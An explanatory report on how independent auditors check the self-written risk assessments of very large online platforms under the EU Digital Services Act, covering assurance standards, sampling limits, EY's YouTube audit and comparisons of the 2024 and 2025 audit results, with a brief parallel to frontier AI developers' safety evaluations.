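# How independent auditors verify safety assessments they cannot fully inspect

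## What does it mean to audit a company's own risk assessment?

In an audit of a risk assessment, an outside firm examines a company's own written account of the harm its product could do, including how serious the company thinks each risk is, and gives an opinion on it. Similarly, in a financial audit, managers prepare the accounts and an accounting firm checks them. But much of a risk assessment consists of judgements about how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and whether a safeguard is good enough. An auditor can check a sales figure against an invoice, but has no comparable record for checking a claim that a service poses a low risk to teenagers.

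The fullest working example comes from the European Union. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), the largest online services must assess their own risks every year and pay an independent auditor to check their compliance with the law. Companies published the first audit reports in late 2024. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) surveyed the third round on 1 December 2026, when some of its documents were still unpublished.

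### From designation to publication

The cycle starts when the European Commission, the EU's executive body, designates a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The law classifies platforms and search engines separately but gives them the same duties here, so "very large platform" can refer to both. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox, which brought the total to 28, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. Companies already on the list include Meta, Google, X, TikTok, AliExpress, Booking.com and Pornhub.

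The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company, and by that date the company must have carried out its first risk assessment under Article 34. It repeats the exercise at least once a year, and also before it launches any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. The European Parliament and Council named four groups of "systemic risks" that every assessment has to cover:

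- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, such as privacy, free expression and the rights of the child
- harm to public debate, elections and public security
- harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

For each risk, the company weighs probability and severity. It also considers how its own systems affect the risk, including its content moderation, advertising and the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years.

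Article 35 then requires the company to address the risks it found with mitigation measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". The law lists many possible measures, such as redesigning a feature, changing moderation, testing an algorithm or verifying ages, but does not require every company to adopt any particular one.

Article 37 then requires an independent audit at least once a year, at the company's expense. The risk assessment is one of many obligations the auditor examines. The audit covers the whole chapter of the DSA that sets out platforms' duties, together with any voluntary codes the company has signed, and the auditor gives a separate conclusion on each obligation.

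If the auditor's report is not fully positive, it must include recommendations and a timetable. The company then has one month to respond with an audit implementation report. It can refuse the recommendations if it explains why and describes what it has done instead. The auditor cannot make the company adopt them. The Commission is responsible for enforcement and can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the summary of the law in Peers (2026), *Digital Services Act*.

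Publication is the last step. The company must send its reports to the regulators promptly on completion, but it has up to three months after receiving the audit report to make them public. The Commission designated X, formerly Twitter, in April 2023 and received the company's first risk assessment that September. X's auditor finished in August 2024, and X published the assessment, with passages removed, on 27 November 2024, more than fourteen months after the Commission received it. These dates come from the *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*, which the European Ombudsman, the office that investigates EU institutions, issued after a journalist complained.

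### Three readers of the same assessment

The auditor, the regulator and the public each receive something different, and the word "withheld" changes its meaning with the reader.

Platforms must give auditors access to "all relevant data and premises" and answer their spoken and written questions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets out the detailed audit rules, extends this access to personal data, internal documents, computer systems, test environments, staff and subcontractors, wherever the audit needs them. A company that withholds such access breaks its duty to cooperate, and the missing evidence may leave the auditor unable to reach any conclusion on the obligation concerned.

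The regulators here are the Commission and the Digital Services Coordinator, a national authority in the country where the company has its EU base. Both receive the complete reports, including the passages the company cut from the public version and its reasons for cutting them. They do not automatically receive the underlying material, such as test records or internal correspondence, but they can demand it. A regulator therefore lacks this material only if it has not asked for it or the company is refusing a legal request to hand it over.

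Everyone except the auditor and the regulator reads the public version. A company may lawfully remove confidential information from it, as well as information that would expose weaknesses in the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. The auditor and the regulator may both have read the removed text. In X's case, the Commission relied partly on the risk assessment when it opened a formal investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the public could read any of the document.

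### What an assurance opinion is

Accountants call this kind of work an assurance engagement. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) reports that the first DSA auditors worked to ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. Under the standard's definition, a practitioner gathers enough good evidence to state a conclusion that gives other people more confidence in information for which somebody else is responsible (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, 2022).

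The standard distinguishes two kinds of engagement. In an attestation engagement, the company or another party evaluates the subject and the practitioner checks the result. In a direct engagement, the practitioner evaluates the subject. An audit of a company's own risk assessment is closer to attestation, since the platform has already rated its risks and the auditor does not redo the work from scratch. But under Article 34, a DSA auditor concludes whether the company met its legal duty to identify, analyse and assess its risks diligently. A positive conclusion does not certify that the platform is safe. Scott and Jahangir make a similar point about the 2026 documents, which in their view do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

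To answer any such question, the auditor needs criteria to judge against. For a financial statement, these are accounting rules that many companies share. The DSA sets no numerical test of diligence, and the European Commission has auditors define their criteria from the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor its compliance. Weak benchmarks therefore weaken the audit's criteria and the conclusions based on them. More modest wording in the opinion does not fix this. *Using ISAE 3000 in sustainability assurance engagements*, guidance from the international accountancy federation (IFAC), says that deficient criteria "cannot be remedied by lowering the level of assurance".

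The auditor also needs evidence, and the standard treats its quantity and quality separately. A thousand screenshots from a company's internal dashboard are a lot of evidence, but they are poor evidence if the dashboard miscounts.

The level of assurance determines how much confidence the auditor expresses. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and states a positive opinion that the company met the criteria. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a greater risk of error, and reports only that they found nothing to suggest that the company failed to meet the criteria. An auditor who looked in few places could truthfully report this. DSA auditors must reach reasonable assurance on every obligation. The European Commission defines reasonable assurance as a "high but not absolute" level.

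An auditor who is able to reach a conclusion has three to choose from. "Positive" means that the company complied. "Positive with comments" means that it complied, but the auditor has remarks on the company's benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not alter the verdict. "Negative" means that it did not comply. A single negative conclusion on any of the DSA's duties makes the overall opinion on those duties negative, so a platform reported to have "failed its audit" may have received one negative conclusion or many.

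Sometimes the auditor cannot reach reasonable assurance either way. In accounting, the auditor then usually issues a disclaimer of opinion, a statement that they draw no conclusion because the evidence is insufficient. Under ISAE 3000, a practitioner in this position must disclaim or, where the law allows, withdraw, unless a conclusion with a stated exception would be enough for the report's readers. The DSA does not list the disclaimer among its three conclusions, but requires the auditor to explain why an element could not be audited. A disclaimer leaves open whether there was a breach, so it should not be read as a mild form of a negative conclusion, which rests on evidence of one.

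### Four claims an auditor might confirm

Suppose a video platform adds live voice rooms where strangers can talk to one another. In its risk assessment, the company states that it assessed the danger to children under its standard procedure before launch. It reports that, in tests, its age filter kept 97 per cent of accounts belonging to under-16s out of rooms with unknown adults, and it rates the remaining risk as low. An auditor could try to confirm any of four claims about this assessment.

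1. The assessment exists. The auditor asks for the document and checks its date, because a feature with a critical impact on risk needs an assessment before launch. A dated file settles the matter, even if it is a single page that somebody wrote in an afternoon.

2. The company followed its stated procedure. Say the procedure calls for a review by child-safety specialists and the signature of a senior manager. The auditor reads the minutes, interviews the reviewers and looks for the signature. All of them may have done exactly what the procedure required and still have approved a wrong number.

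3. The reported results are accurate. The auditor obtains the test records and recalculates the 97 per cent or, better, draws a new sample of accounts and runs the test again. Solarova and colleagues list this technique, re-performance, among the five that auditors inherited from financial work; the others are inspecting records, observing a process, questioning staff and seeking confirmation from third parties. Re-performance requires access to data and working systems, where a check on procedure can often rely on documents and interviews.

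4. The conclusion about risk is sound. The 97 per cent may be right and "low" may still be wrong. If two million under-16s hold accounts, the other 3 per cent comes to 60,000 children. And if the company identified under-16s by the birth dates they typed in at sign-up, children who lied about their age are missing from the test altogether. Whether the risk is low depends on how often adults in such rooms approach children, what happens when they do, and how quickly anyone notices. To judge that, the auditor needs to know about child safety as well as auditing, and has to be willing to tell a paying client that its reasoning is poor.

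The European Commission's audit rules cover all four claims, although the DSA does not divide the work this way. Auditors have to check that the company assessed its risks on time, test the internal controls over the process, and look for material errors in information the law requires the company to publish. They also have to evaluate whether the company's conclusions are sound, by judging whether its assessment of each risk was "appropriate" and whether its mitigation measures are effective.

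Auditors sometimes go that far. In 2026 Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that it would push people towards less safe alternatives and endanger adults' privacy. Scott and Jahangir report that its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and found the company non-compliant on the protection of minors for the second year running. In other cases a "positive" may rest mostly on documents and interviews. Readers have to check the description of the audit procedures to find out which of the four claims the auditor tested.

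### The counterpart in frontier AI

OpenAI, whose ChatGPT is now on the Commission's list, is also a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes identify these companies by how much computing they use in training and, for the heavier duties, by revenue. A frontier developer's safety framework is a published document listing the dangerous capabilities the company tests for, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and what it will do if it finds them. Its internal safety evaluations are tests it runs on its own model, or on the safeguards around it, to judge the risk of severe harm. A developer's statement that it tested a model and found the risk acceptable contains the same four claims as the statement about voice rooms. Outsiders want someone to check it because the company that designs the test, runs it and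 interprets the score also earns money if the model goes on sale. They can seldom repeat the tests themselves, since a test may involve an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards switched off, or questions too dangerous to publish.

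## What does an auditor actually do with a risk assessment?

Article 5 of Delegated Regulation 2024/436 requires the company to describe its internal controls for every audited obligation before the auditor carries out any procedure. The European Commission defines an internal control as any measure, including a process or a test, that the company uses to monitor and ensure its compliance. For example, a company might require a senior manager to approve each risk rating, or check a moderation system's error rate every week.

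The company also hands over the indicators it tracks, its past and present measurements, and the benchmarks it uses to judge itself. Many DSA duties depend on words the law doesn't define, and the benchmarks supply the definitions. Holznagel reports in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* that Facebook defines "timely" handling of users' complaints as 72 hours. The company must also explain who makes which decisions, where it keeps its data and how its algorithmic systems interact.

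### Planning the work

Before choosing any procedures, the auditor estimates the audit risk for each obligation, meaning the risk of reaching the wrong conclusion about it. This has three parts:

- Inherent risk comes from the service and the obligation themselves. A video app popular with children has more ways to fail at protecting minors than a hotel-booking site.
- Control risk is the risk that the company's own controls do not prevent a misstatement, or catch and correct it in time. A misstatement is any omission, misrepresentation or error in what the company gives the auditor, deliberate or not. It can also lie in a test environment that the company has set up.
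- Detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses a misstatement that matters.

The Delegated Regulation prescribes no formula, but financial auditors often treat audit risk as the product of inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. Suppose an auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8 and control risk at 0.5, and will accept a 5 per cent chance of a wrong conclusion. Detection risk must then be no higher than 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. The auditor cannot change inherent or control risk, so they must do enough work to bring detection risk down to that level.

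The auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the point beyond which errors or deviations would affect the conclusion. The threshold can be a number or a description. The audit report must state it for each obligation, along with the audit criteria and the procedures the auditor planned.

### When the auditor has to test an algorithm

Auditors distinguish between testing a control and examining what it is meant to control. If managers must approve every risk rating, an auditor tests the control by picking some ratings and checking whether managers approved them. Judging whether the ratings are any good takes substantive work, which means examining the ratings themselves.

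Article 10(5) sets the minimum for both. For every obligation, the auditor must analyse and test the company's internal controls. The auditor must then analyse the company's actual compliance, including that of its algorithmic systems, through what the European Commission calls "substantive analytical procedures", which involve drawing inferences from information such as documents and logs. Direct tests of compliance, such as measurements or experiments, are compulsory only if the auditor has "reasonable doubts" or decides that reasonable assurance requires them.

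An auditor with no doubts can therefore meet the minimum for a recommender system without experimenting on it. Article 10(4) lists what gives rise to doubts. The first is the auditor's own scepticism, which is nearly circular. The second is outside evidence pointing to audit risks, such as Commission guidance or reports from the European Board for Digital Services, the body that brings together national regulators. The third is an event during the audit, such as a crisis, that requires the company to do more.

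Holznagel argues that the research, press coverage and whistleblower accounts about recommender systems should leave any auditor with reasonable doubts. The regulation's list of sources for such doubts is not exhaustive, which helps his case, although the outside sources it names are regulators' publications and other audit reports. The preamble also supports him. It states that methods for auditing algorithmic systems "should include tests", and suggests reproducing the company's accuracy figures, collecting data from the live service and trying to defeat its protections. But a preamble only guides interpretation and creates no duties of its own, and the binding text requires less.

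### What Articles 13 and 14 add

Articles 13 and 14 set out specific questions for the risk assessment and the mitigation measures. Most cover both how the company did something and whether the result was appropriate. Under Article 13, the auditor examines how the company identified its risks, including regional and linguistic differences, how it analysed each risk's probability and severity, and whether it did both appropriately. The auditor also checks what sources the company used, whether it tested its assumptions with the groups most affected, and whether it correctly identified which new features needed an assessment before launch.

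Article 14 requires the auditor to judge the mitigation measures against the standard in Article 35, partly by comparing how the company dealt with the risks before and after it introduced the measures. The auditor must also consider the measures the company chose not to adopt, and whether its reasons were sound.

The second half of each pair is about soundness, the last of the four claims. Holznagel concedes that most of the detail in these articles is about the "how", which could encourage auditors to check only that.

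### Five ways of gathering evidence

The five ISAE 3000 techniques that Solarova and colleagues list do not all support the same claims. The earlier voice rooms example shows the limits of what each can support.

- Inspection of records, policies, code or system settings can prove that the assessment exists and, if the records are reliable, that staff followed the procedure. With the raw test data, it can also support the reported results.
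- Through observation, an auditor who sits in on a child-safety review learns that staff followed the procedure that day.
- Inquiry, or questioning staff, helps an auditor understand a procedure, but the answers are weak evidence that anyone followed it unless something else backs them up.
- What confirmation supports depends on the third party. A children's charity could confirm that the company consulted it, which supports a claim about procedure. An outside laboratory that ran the age-filter test could confirm the result.
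- Re-performance is the strongest support for a reported result such as the 97 per cent.

None of the five shows on its own that a conclusion about risk is sound. An auditor who reruns the company's scoring formula on the company's inputs and gets the same "low" rating has checked only the arithmetic. To check the conclusion, the auditor has to ask whether the formula and inputs were right, and would ideally rate the risk independently and compare the results.

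Solarova and colleagues also object that these techniques check a system at one point in time. Such a check suits an approval process that stays the same until someone changes it, but a recommender system responds differently to different users and keeps changing. The company's explanations may also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented. An auditor who relied on such explanations would be checking the system against false information it had produced.

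### EY's audit of YouTube

EY, one of the four largest accounting firms, audited YouTube for the period from 28 August 2023 to 31 May 2024. Its procedures appear in Google's *Independent Audit on YouTube* (2024), the public version of the audit report.

EY's first criterion for Article 34(1), the core duty to assess risks, repeats the legal requirement that the company must have "diligently identified, analyzed and assessed" its systemic risks. EY judges diligence against YouTube's own Playbook, an internal document describing its risk assessment method, so by that benchmark YouTube was diligent if it followed its own method. EY did, however, review the Playbook, judge its design appropriate, and add the questions in Article 13 to its criteria.

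The table matches EY's main procedures to the claims they can support.

| Question | Evidence EY lists | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Did YouTube finish the assessment on time? | Emails showing that the Commission received it on 28 August 2023 | The assessment exists |
| Did it follow a set method? | The Playbook, the assessment documents, meeting invitations and slide decks | Staff followed the procedure |
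| Were compliance staff and senior management involved? | Agendas, minutes and the compliance team's own review | Staff followed the procedure |
| Did it rate the risks appropriately? | Scoring criteria, thresholds and written reasons, plus answers from management | Staff followed the procedure; some support for soundness |
| Did it test its assumptions with affected groups? | Answers from management; invitations, attendance records and blog posts about events with a sample of expert organisations | Staff followed the procedure |
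| Did any new feature need its own assessment? | A written policy, and management's explanations of a sample of features | Staff followed the procedure; some support for soundness |
| Did YouTube describe its recommender system correctly? | Model documentation and code, compared with the published list of main parameters | The published information is accurate |

EY came closest to testing soundness when it looked at the risk ratings. It inspected the reasoning behind the probability and severity scores, asked further questions where necessary and concluded that the assessment was "appropriate". It doesn't list any ratings that it worked out independently. It also recommended that YouTube record enough information "to support reperformance of risk rating as part of audit testing". This suggests that the existing files weren't enough for someone to redo every rating, so EY probably based its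 conclusion partly on what managers told it.

EY found that YouTube did not formalise its policy for identifying new features with a critical impact on risk until 7 February 2024, more than five months into the audited period. Management said YouTube had launched no such feature. EY sampled the features YouTube had launched, asked management about each one and accepted the explanations. It then recommended that YouTube keep evidence that staff apply the policy.

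EY's conclusion on Article 34(1) was "positive with comments". Its focus on process is defensible, because the law requires diligence, and someone can be diligent and still misjudge a risk. But Article 13 also requires the auditor to check whether the company identified and assessed its risks appropriately, and attendance records are weak evidence of that.

The second audit, for the year to May 2025, reached the same conclusion. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), EY repeated its recommendation about re-performing the ratings. The original deadline of 28 August 2025 had not yet passed, and Google says it added the missing information by then.

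The first-year conclusion on mitigation is harder to defend. EY gave YouTube a plain "positive" on Article 35(1), which requires effective mitigation measures. By the end of the audited period, YouTube had not finished validating any of the enhanced measures it had planned in response to its first risk assessment. EY therefore treated the criterion on effectiveness as not applicable, noting "no instances to test". EY had examined how YouTube chose and tracked its measures but had no evidence of whether the new ones worked, which a reader could not tell from the word "positive" alone.

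YouTube's audit was typical of the first round. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly limited their work on Articles 34 and 35 to checking procedures. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer policies on when a new feature needs a risk assessment. Albert points out that this let them avoid judging whether a particular feature should have had one, which would have required deciding what counts as a "critical impact".

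### No assurance on the algorithms

Describing the inherent limitations of its work, EY states that it examined only certain aspects of YouTube's algorithmic systems, and only as far as it needed to gather evidence of compliance. It adds that algorithms may not consistently work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. It therefore gives no opinion "nor any form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring" of these systems. EY used the same words a year later in its audit of the Google Play app store (Google, 2025).

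Holznagel found similar statements in KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn, and calls EY's version a "white flag". He thinks that if an algorithm may be biased or unreliable, that is a reason to investigate it. Article 34(2) requires the company to assess how the design of its recommender system affects each risk, and an auditor with no view of that design has little basis for judging whether the company's analysis was appropriate. This problem remains even on a milder reading, in which EY stands by its conclusions on individual obligations and is only declining to certify the algorithms as a whole.

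EY did test the recommender system where a duty had a result it could observe. Article 38 requires platforms to offer recommendations that do not rely on profiling the user. EY switched profiling off, compared the recommendations before and after, and concluded that the option worked. Nobody has defined an equally clear result to look for when testing whether a recommender system makes teenagers' mental health worse.

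### Whose reading of the law?

Holznagel attributes much of this to the audit criteria. He expected auditors to explain what each duty requires and then measure the company against it. He found that in its Facebook audit, EY used the text of the law as the criterion, sometimes with "Management's definition" of an unclear term. He found no case in which EY offered a substantive interpretation of its own. Under the service agreement attached to the report, EY would not provide "opinions of legal interpretation".

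Holznagel gives an example of what this can miss. Facebook and Instagram also have to offer recommendations without profiling, but campaign groups complained that the platforms did not save a user's choice to turn profiling off. EY did not raise the problem, and he thinks this is because EY had never worked out whether the law requires platforms to save that choice.

Auditors say that defining the criteria is not their job. EY writes in the YouTube audit that its professional standards prohibit it from developing its own criteria, and that management is responsible for legal interpretation. EY does assess whether the company's benchmarks are reasonable. If one is inadequate, EY concludes either that the company did not meet the obligation or that EY lacks the criteria to reach a conclusion. The audit firm Forvis Mazars argued in its feedback on the audit rules that results will only be comparable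 if audits use common criteria, and that the auditor "should not be held responsible for defining such criteria".

The European Commission's position offers some support to each side. The rule that auditors base their criteria on the company's benchmarks favours the auditors, as does the "positive with comments" opinion, which lets them find a company compliant by its own benchmarks while criticising those benchmarks. Holznagel replies that the benchmarks can supply the units of measurement but can't determine what the law means, because the DSA requires auditors to assess compliance with the DSA itself.

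Holznagel is right that an auditor cannot call a benchmark reasonable without some idea of what the law requires. If a company defined "timely" as two years, EY would presumably reject the definition, which would mean interpreting the law. So auditors already interpret the law to some extent, and the disagreement is over how much they should do so and whether they should explain it. FTI Consulting went further in its audit of X, applying specific readability tests to decide whether the platform's terms were in plain language and disclosing the benchmark it used. Other auditors might choose different tests, which is the inconsistency that Forvis Mazars wants to avoid. Holznagel accepts it, and expects competing interpretations to help regulators and companies settle what the law means.

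### What a clean sample can support

Auditors rarely check every case. Article 12 lets them take a sample if it is representative and the company does not interfere with the selection. They can then calculate how strong a conclusion the sample supports.

If a control fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that *n* randomly chosen cases all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the control fails 5 per cent of the time, the chance that 59 cases all pass is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8 per cent. An auditor who finds no failures in 59 cases can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent, but cannot claim a much lower rate from the sample alone. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the auditor needs 29,956 cases without a failure. If one case fails, the auditor needs about 47,000 cases in total.

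In the YouTube audit, EY generally tested 25 cases from a large population when it had evidence from several controls or other procedures. If it had only one control to test, or did not rely on controls at all, it did additional work or enlarged the sample, for example to 60. Sixty cases with no failures support a failure rate below about 5 per cent, and 25 support one below about 11 per cent. EY combined its samples with other evidence, so these figures reflect only what the samples added to its overall confidence.

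Sixty cases fit EY's materiality threshold well. EY treated a problem as material if a control worked for less than 95 per cent of the audited period, if the error rate exceeded 5 per cent, or if there was some "other material qualitative variance". It applied this threshold to YouTube's assessment of systemic risks and to YouTube's duty to publish a contact point for regulators. An outage of up to 5 per cent of the period, about two weeks in this case, may be tolerable for a contact page but could be disastrous for a control that keeps adults away from children. EY can use the qualitative clause to treat a rarer but more serious failure as material, but only if it detects that failure.

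Random sampling is unlikely to find a rare harm. Suppose that in one of every 10,000 voice-room sessions involving a child, an adult persuades the child to move to a private chat. On a platform with a million such sessions a day, this happens about 100 times a day. An auditor who reviews 60 random sessions has a 99.4 per cent chance of seeing none of these cases. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one, the auditor would have to review about 30,000 sessions. At five minutes each, that would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

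Small groups pose a similar problem. If a tenth of the users are minors, a sample of 60 users will include about six of them. If all six cases are clean, the auditor can conclude only that the failure rate among minors is below 39 per cent. Article 12 tells auditors to consider minors and vulnerable groups when they design a sample, which in practice means drawing a separate and much larger sample of those groups.

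For rare and severe failures, auditors have better options than a larger random sample. They can review the company's complete incident records, search all its logs automatically for warning signs, or have specialists try to get past a safeguard. Specialists may find in an afternoon a failure that 30,000 random cases would miss, because they look where failure is most likely, as a determined offender would. But their search does not produce a failure rate, and if they find nothing, the auditor knows only that those specialists did not get past the safeguard with the access and time they had.

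## What have three rounds of platform audits found?

In the first two rounds, auditors concluded that the platforms met most of their duties, yet gave nearly every service a negative overall opinion. The most complete count is KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), which compares the 19 reports of the first round with 23 from the second. KPMG took the auditors' conclusions from the public versions of the reports and did not reassess them. The comparison includes some of KPMG's own work, because the firm audited Amazon's store, AliExpress and TikTok in the first round (Zornetta, *Beyond Self-Reporting*, 2026).

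| Conclusions on individual obligations | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

KPMG describes this as steady improvement, but results improved for some duties and worsened for others. For recommender systems, negative conclusions fell from between 13 and 25 per cent, depending on the duty, to none. For Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content what they decided and how to challenge it, negative conclusions rose from 15 to 43 per cent, the worst result for any duty in 2025. Auditors also found that nearly a quarter of services failed to prioritise reports from "trusted flaggers", organisations that regulators have recognised as experts in spotting illegal content. Auditors had reached no negative conclusions on that duty the year before.

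### Obligations without a conclusion

KPMG evidently left obligations on which the auditor reached no conclusion out of its three headline shares, which add up to 100 per cent in both years. Its chart of individual services does include them. Averaged across the 23 services, the chart's 2025 figures are about 76 per cent positive, 14 per cent positive with comments, 6 per cent negative and 4 per cent without a conclusion. Removing the last group raises the positive share to 79 per cent, which is KPMG's headline figure.

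Leaving out the cases where auditors decline to conclude could make results look better when nothing has improved. Suppose auditors reach 100 conclusions, 11 of them negative. The next year the companies behave as before, but the Commission opens new investigations and the auditors decline to conclude on five of the 11 failures. Six of the remaining 95 conclusions are negative, so the negative share falls from 11 to about 6 per cent, the same drop that KPMG reports.

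This probably doesn't explain the real drop, because auditors seem to have left more obligations without a conclusion in 2024 than in 2025. Zornetta's table for 2024 lists 110 out of 1,305 applicable obligations, or about 8 per cent. Auditors attributed 53 to Commission investigations and could not reach a conclusion on the other 57. Counting obligations without a conclusion lowers the positive share to roughly 66 per cent in 2024 and 76 per cent in 2025, which makes the improvement larger. The comparison is rough because Zornetta and KPMG classified the reports differently and four services joined in 2025.

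The omission has a bigger effect on how good the results look in any one year. The missing conclusions are concentrated among social media platforms that the Commission is already investigating, and often concern the duties it suspects those platforms of breaching. A share that excludes them leaves out some of the most doubtful cases.

### One negative conclusion is enough

Google received negative overall opinions for all five services in its 2025 results, even though it had met most of its obligations. EY audited 352 obligations across the services and found that Google had complied with 331 of them, or 94 per cent. The other 21 conclusions were negative, and each service had at least one. Under the European Commission's rule, a single negative conclusion makes a service's overall opinion negative.

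Google objects that this "binary standard" gives an inaccurate picture. It points out that a negative conclusion may concern poor documentation or a single incident, and that auditors must record one even if the company fixed the problem during the audited period. Eleven of the 21 negative conclusions concerned problems fixed during that period, and nine of those dated back to the first audit. Google says it fixed another seven after the period ended.

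The rule is hard to satisfy. Google's services had about 70 audited obligations each. If a service had a 99 per cent chance of passing each one, and the results were independent, its chance of receiving no negative conclusions would be 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49 per cent. If a service that good fails about half the time, the audit opinion doesn't help readers tell good services from bad ones.

But Google's 94 per cent gives every obligation the same weight, so publishing a contact address counts as much as assessing the risks to children. It also includes 26 conclusions that were "positive with comments". Without those, the share falls to 87 per cent. A reader would learn more from a list of the failures and how serious they were than from either the percentage or the overall opinion.

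In 2025, 19 of the 23 services received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive one, and Snapchat a "positive with comments". EY gave no overall opinion on Facebook or Instagram because of the number of open Commission investigations. X was in a similar position, with many open investigations and no negative conclusion on any obligation, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion.

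Sources differ on how many of the 19 services received negative overall opinions in 2024. KPMG's chart gives 84 per cent, or 16 services. Compact's *From regulation to reality*, published in December 2024, gives 18. Zornetta's table shows no "not compliant" findings for 11 services, which would leave at most eight with negative opinions.

Under the Commission's rule, the figure should be 18. KPMG's benchmark and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* both describe Wikipedia as the only service without a negative conclusion in 2024, so each of the other 18 must have had at least one. KPMG doesn't explain why its chart has two fewer. Some auditors may have worded their overall opinions differently or withheld them, as EY did for Meta's platforms a year later.

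Zornetta's lower count probably comes from EY's wording. Even when its conclusion is negative, EY often writes that the service complied "in all material respects, except" for a stated failure, which is easy to read as partial compliance. This explanation can be checked against the results for Article 24(1), which requires platforms to publish figures on disputes and suspended accounts. Zornetta lists only X as non-compliant and six services audited by EY as partly compliant. Together they make seven of 19, or 37 per cent, close to the 36 per cent that KPMG reports as negative.

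### Wikipedia's fall from first to last

In 2024 Wikipedia had the best results of any service. Its auditor, the specialist firm Holistic AI, found it compliant with all 77 applicable obligations. A year later Wikipedia had the highest share of negative conclusions in KPMG's benchmark, at 23 per cent. Another 42 per cent were positive with comments, and 35 per cent were positive without comments.

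Wikipedia may have become less compliant, but a fall this large in one year suggests that the measurement changed too. Part of the fall comes from how KPMG counted. In 2025, Wikipedia's auditor gave one conclusion for each article of the law, while most auditors gave one for each paragraph. KPMG copied the conclusion for the article to every obligation in it. Article 16, for example, has six paragraphs, so a failure on one of them could count as six. The only other service KPMG scored this way was Stripchat, which was 100 per cent positive, so the method produced both the lowest and the highest scores in KPMG's chart.

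Auditors can also disagree about how serious a failure is. *Responsibilities and liabilities as a "Very Large Online Platform"* (Bri, HaeB and colleagues, 2024) reported that Wikipedia passed its first audit even though Holistic AI had found "non-material non-compliance" in the languages offered for its terms of use. In 2025 EY gave both YouTube and Google Maps a negative conclusion for failing to publish their terms in all 24 official EU languages. Of YouTube's 33 documents, 24 were missing in at least one language, and 23 of those were missing in only two. The gaps may not have been equally serious, but the same type of failure can lead to a pass or a fail depending on what the auditor considers material.

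A change of auditor can have a similar effect. Zornetta counts nine non-compliant findings in X's first audit, by FTI Consulting. X then replaced FTI with BDO, as Albert reports, and had no negative conclusions in 2025. The second audit report (X, 2025) covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. The fine doesn't prove that BDO was wrong, because it and the audit may concern different months. But the drop from nine to zero is not a safe measure of how much X improved.

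Comparisons between years are most reliable when the same auditor has applied the same criteria to the same obligation. Google's results nearly meet this standard, since EY audited its services in both years. Even then, a better score may only mean that the company has learned to document its work the way the auditor wants.

### Results for risk assessment and mitigation

The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks produced weaker results than the average. KPMG gives these shares for 2025:

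| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess systemic risks, Article 34(1) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Assess how the service's design and systems affect those risks, Article 34(2) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Take effective measures against the risks, Article 35(1) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

There are so few services that 5 per cent is one service and 9 per cent is two. Auditors reached no conclusion on the core assessment duty for about four services, mostly social media platforms under investigation, so the low negative shares don't show that almost every service complied. Of the services that did receive a conclusion, only 39 per cent received a plainly positive one, compared with 79 per cent across all obligations.

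By comparison, 87 per cent of services received a plain "positive" on Article 34(3), which requires companies to keep the documents behind their risk assessments. The existence of a document is the easiest of the four claims to confirm.

KPMG attributes the many comments to the "broad and subjective interpretation" that Articles 34 and 35 allow. In 2024 auditors often found that companies had no formal process for assessing risk. By 2025 most companies had one, and auditors were instead commenting on gaps in the records, especially on new products and features. Auditors also wanted companies to link each mitigation measure to a measurable control, and to record their reasons and deadlines.

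Google's audits contain an example of such a gap. EY recommended that Google's template for assessing new features state whether the feature had changed the service's overall risk or its preparedness, and that Google's tracker cover abandoned mitigation measures and any problems encountered. These are basic things to record, yet all five Google services received "positive with comments" on all three duties in the table.

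The improvement between 2024 and 2025 was therefore mainly in procedure and documentation. Better records will help future auditors check the reasoning behind a risk rating, but they don't show that the ratings became more accurate or that the mitigation measures worked.

### What researchers found when they compared the reports

Zornetta studied all 19 reports from 2024, focusing on the duty to publish accurate information about content moderation. Auditors found 12 services fully compliant with the basic reporting duty, Article 15(1), found faults at six others, and could not reach a conclusion on LinkedIn. EY found that Facebook and Instagram had not reported on their restrictions on users' ability to earn money. X had left out the error rates of its automated moderation systems.

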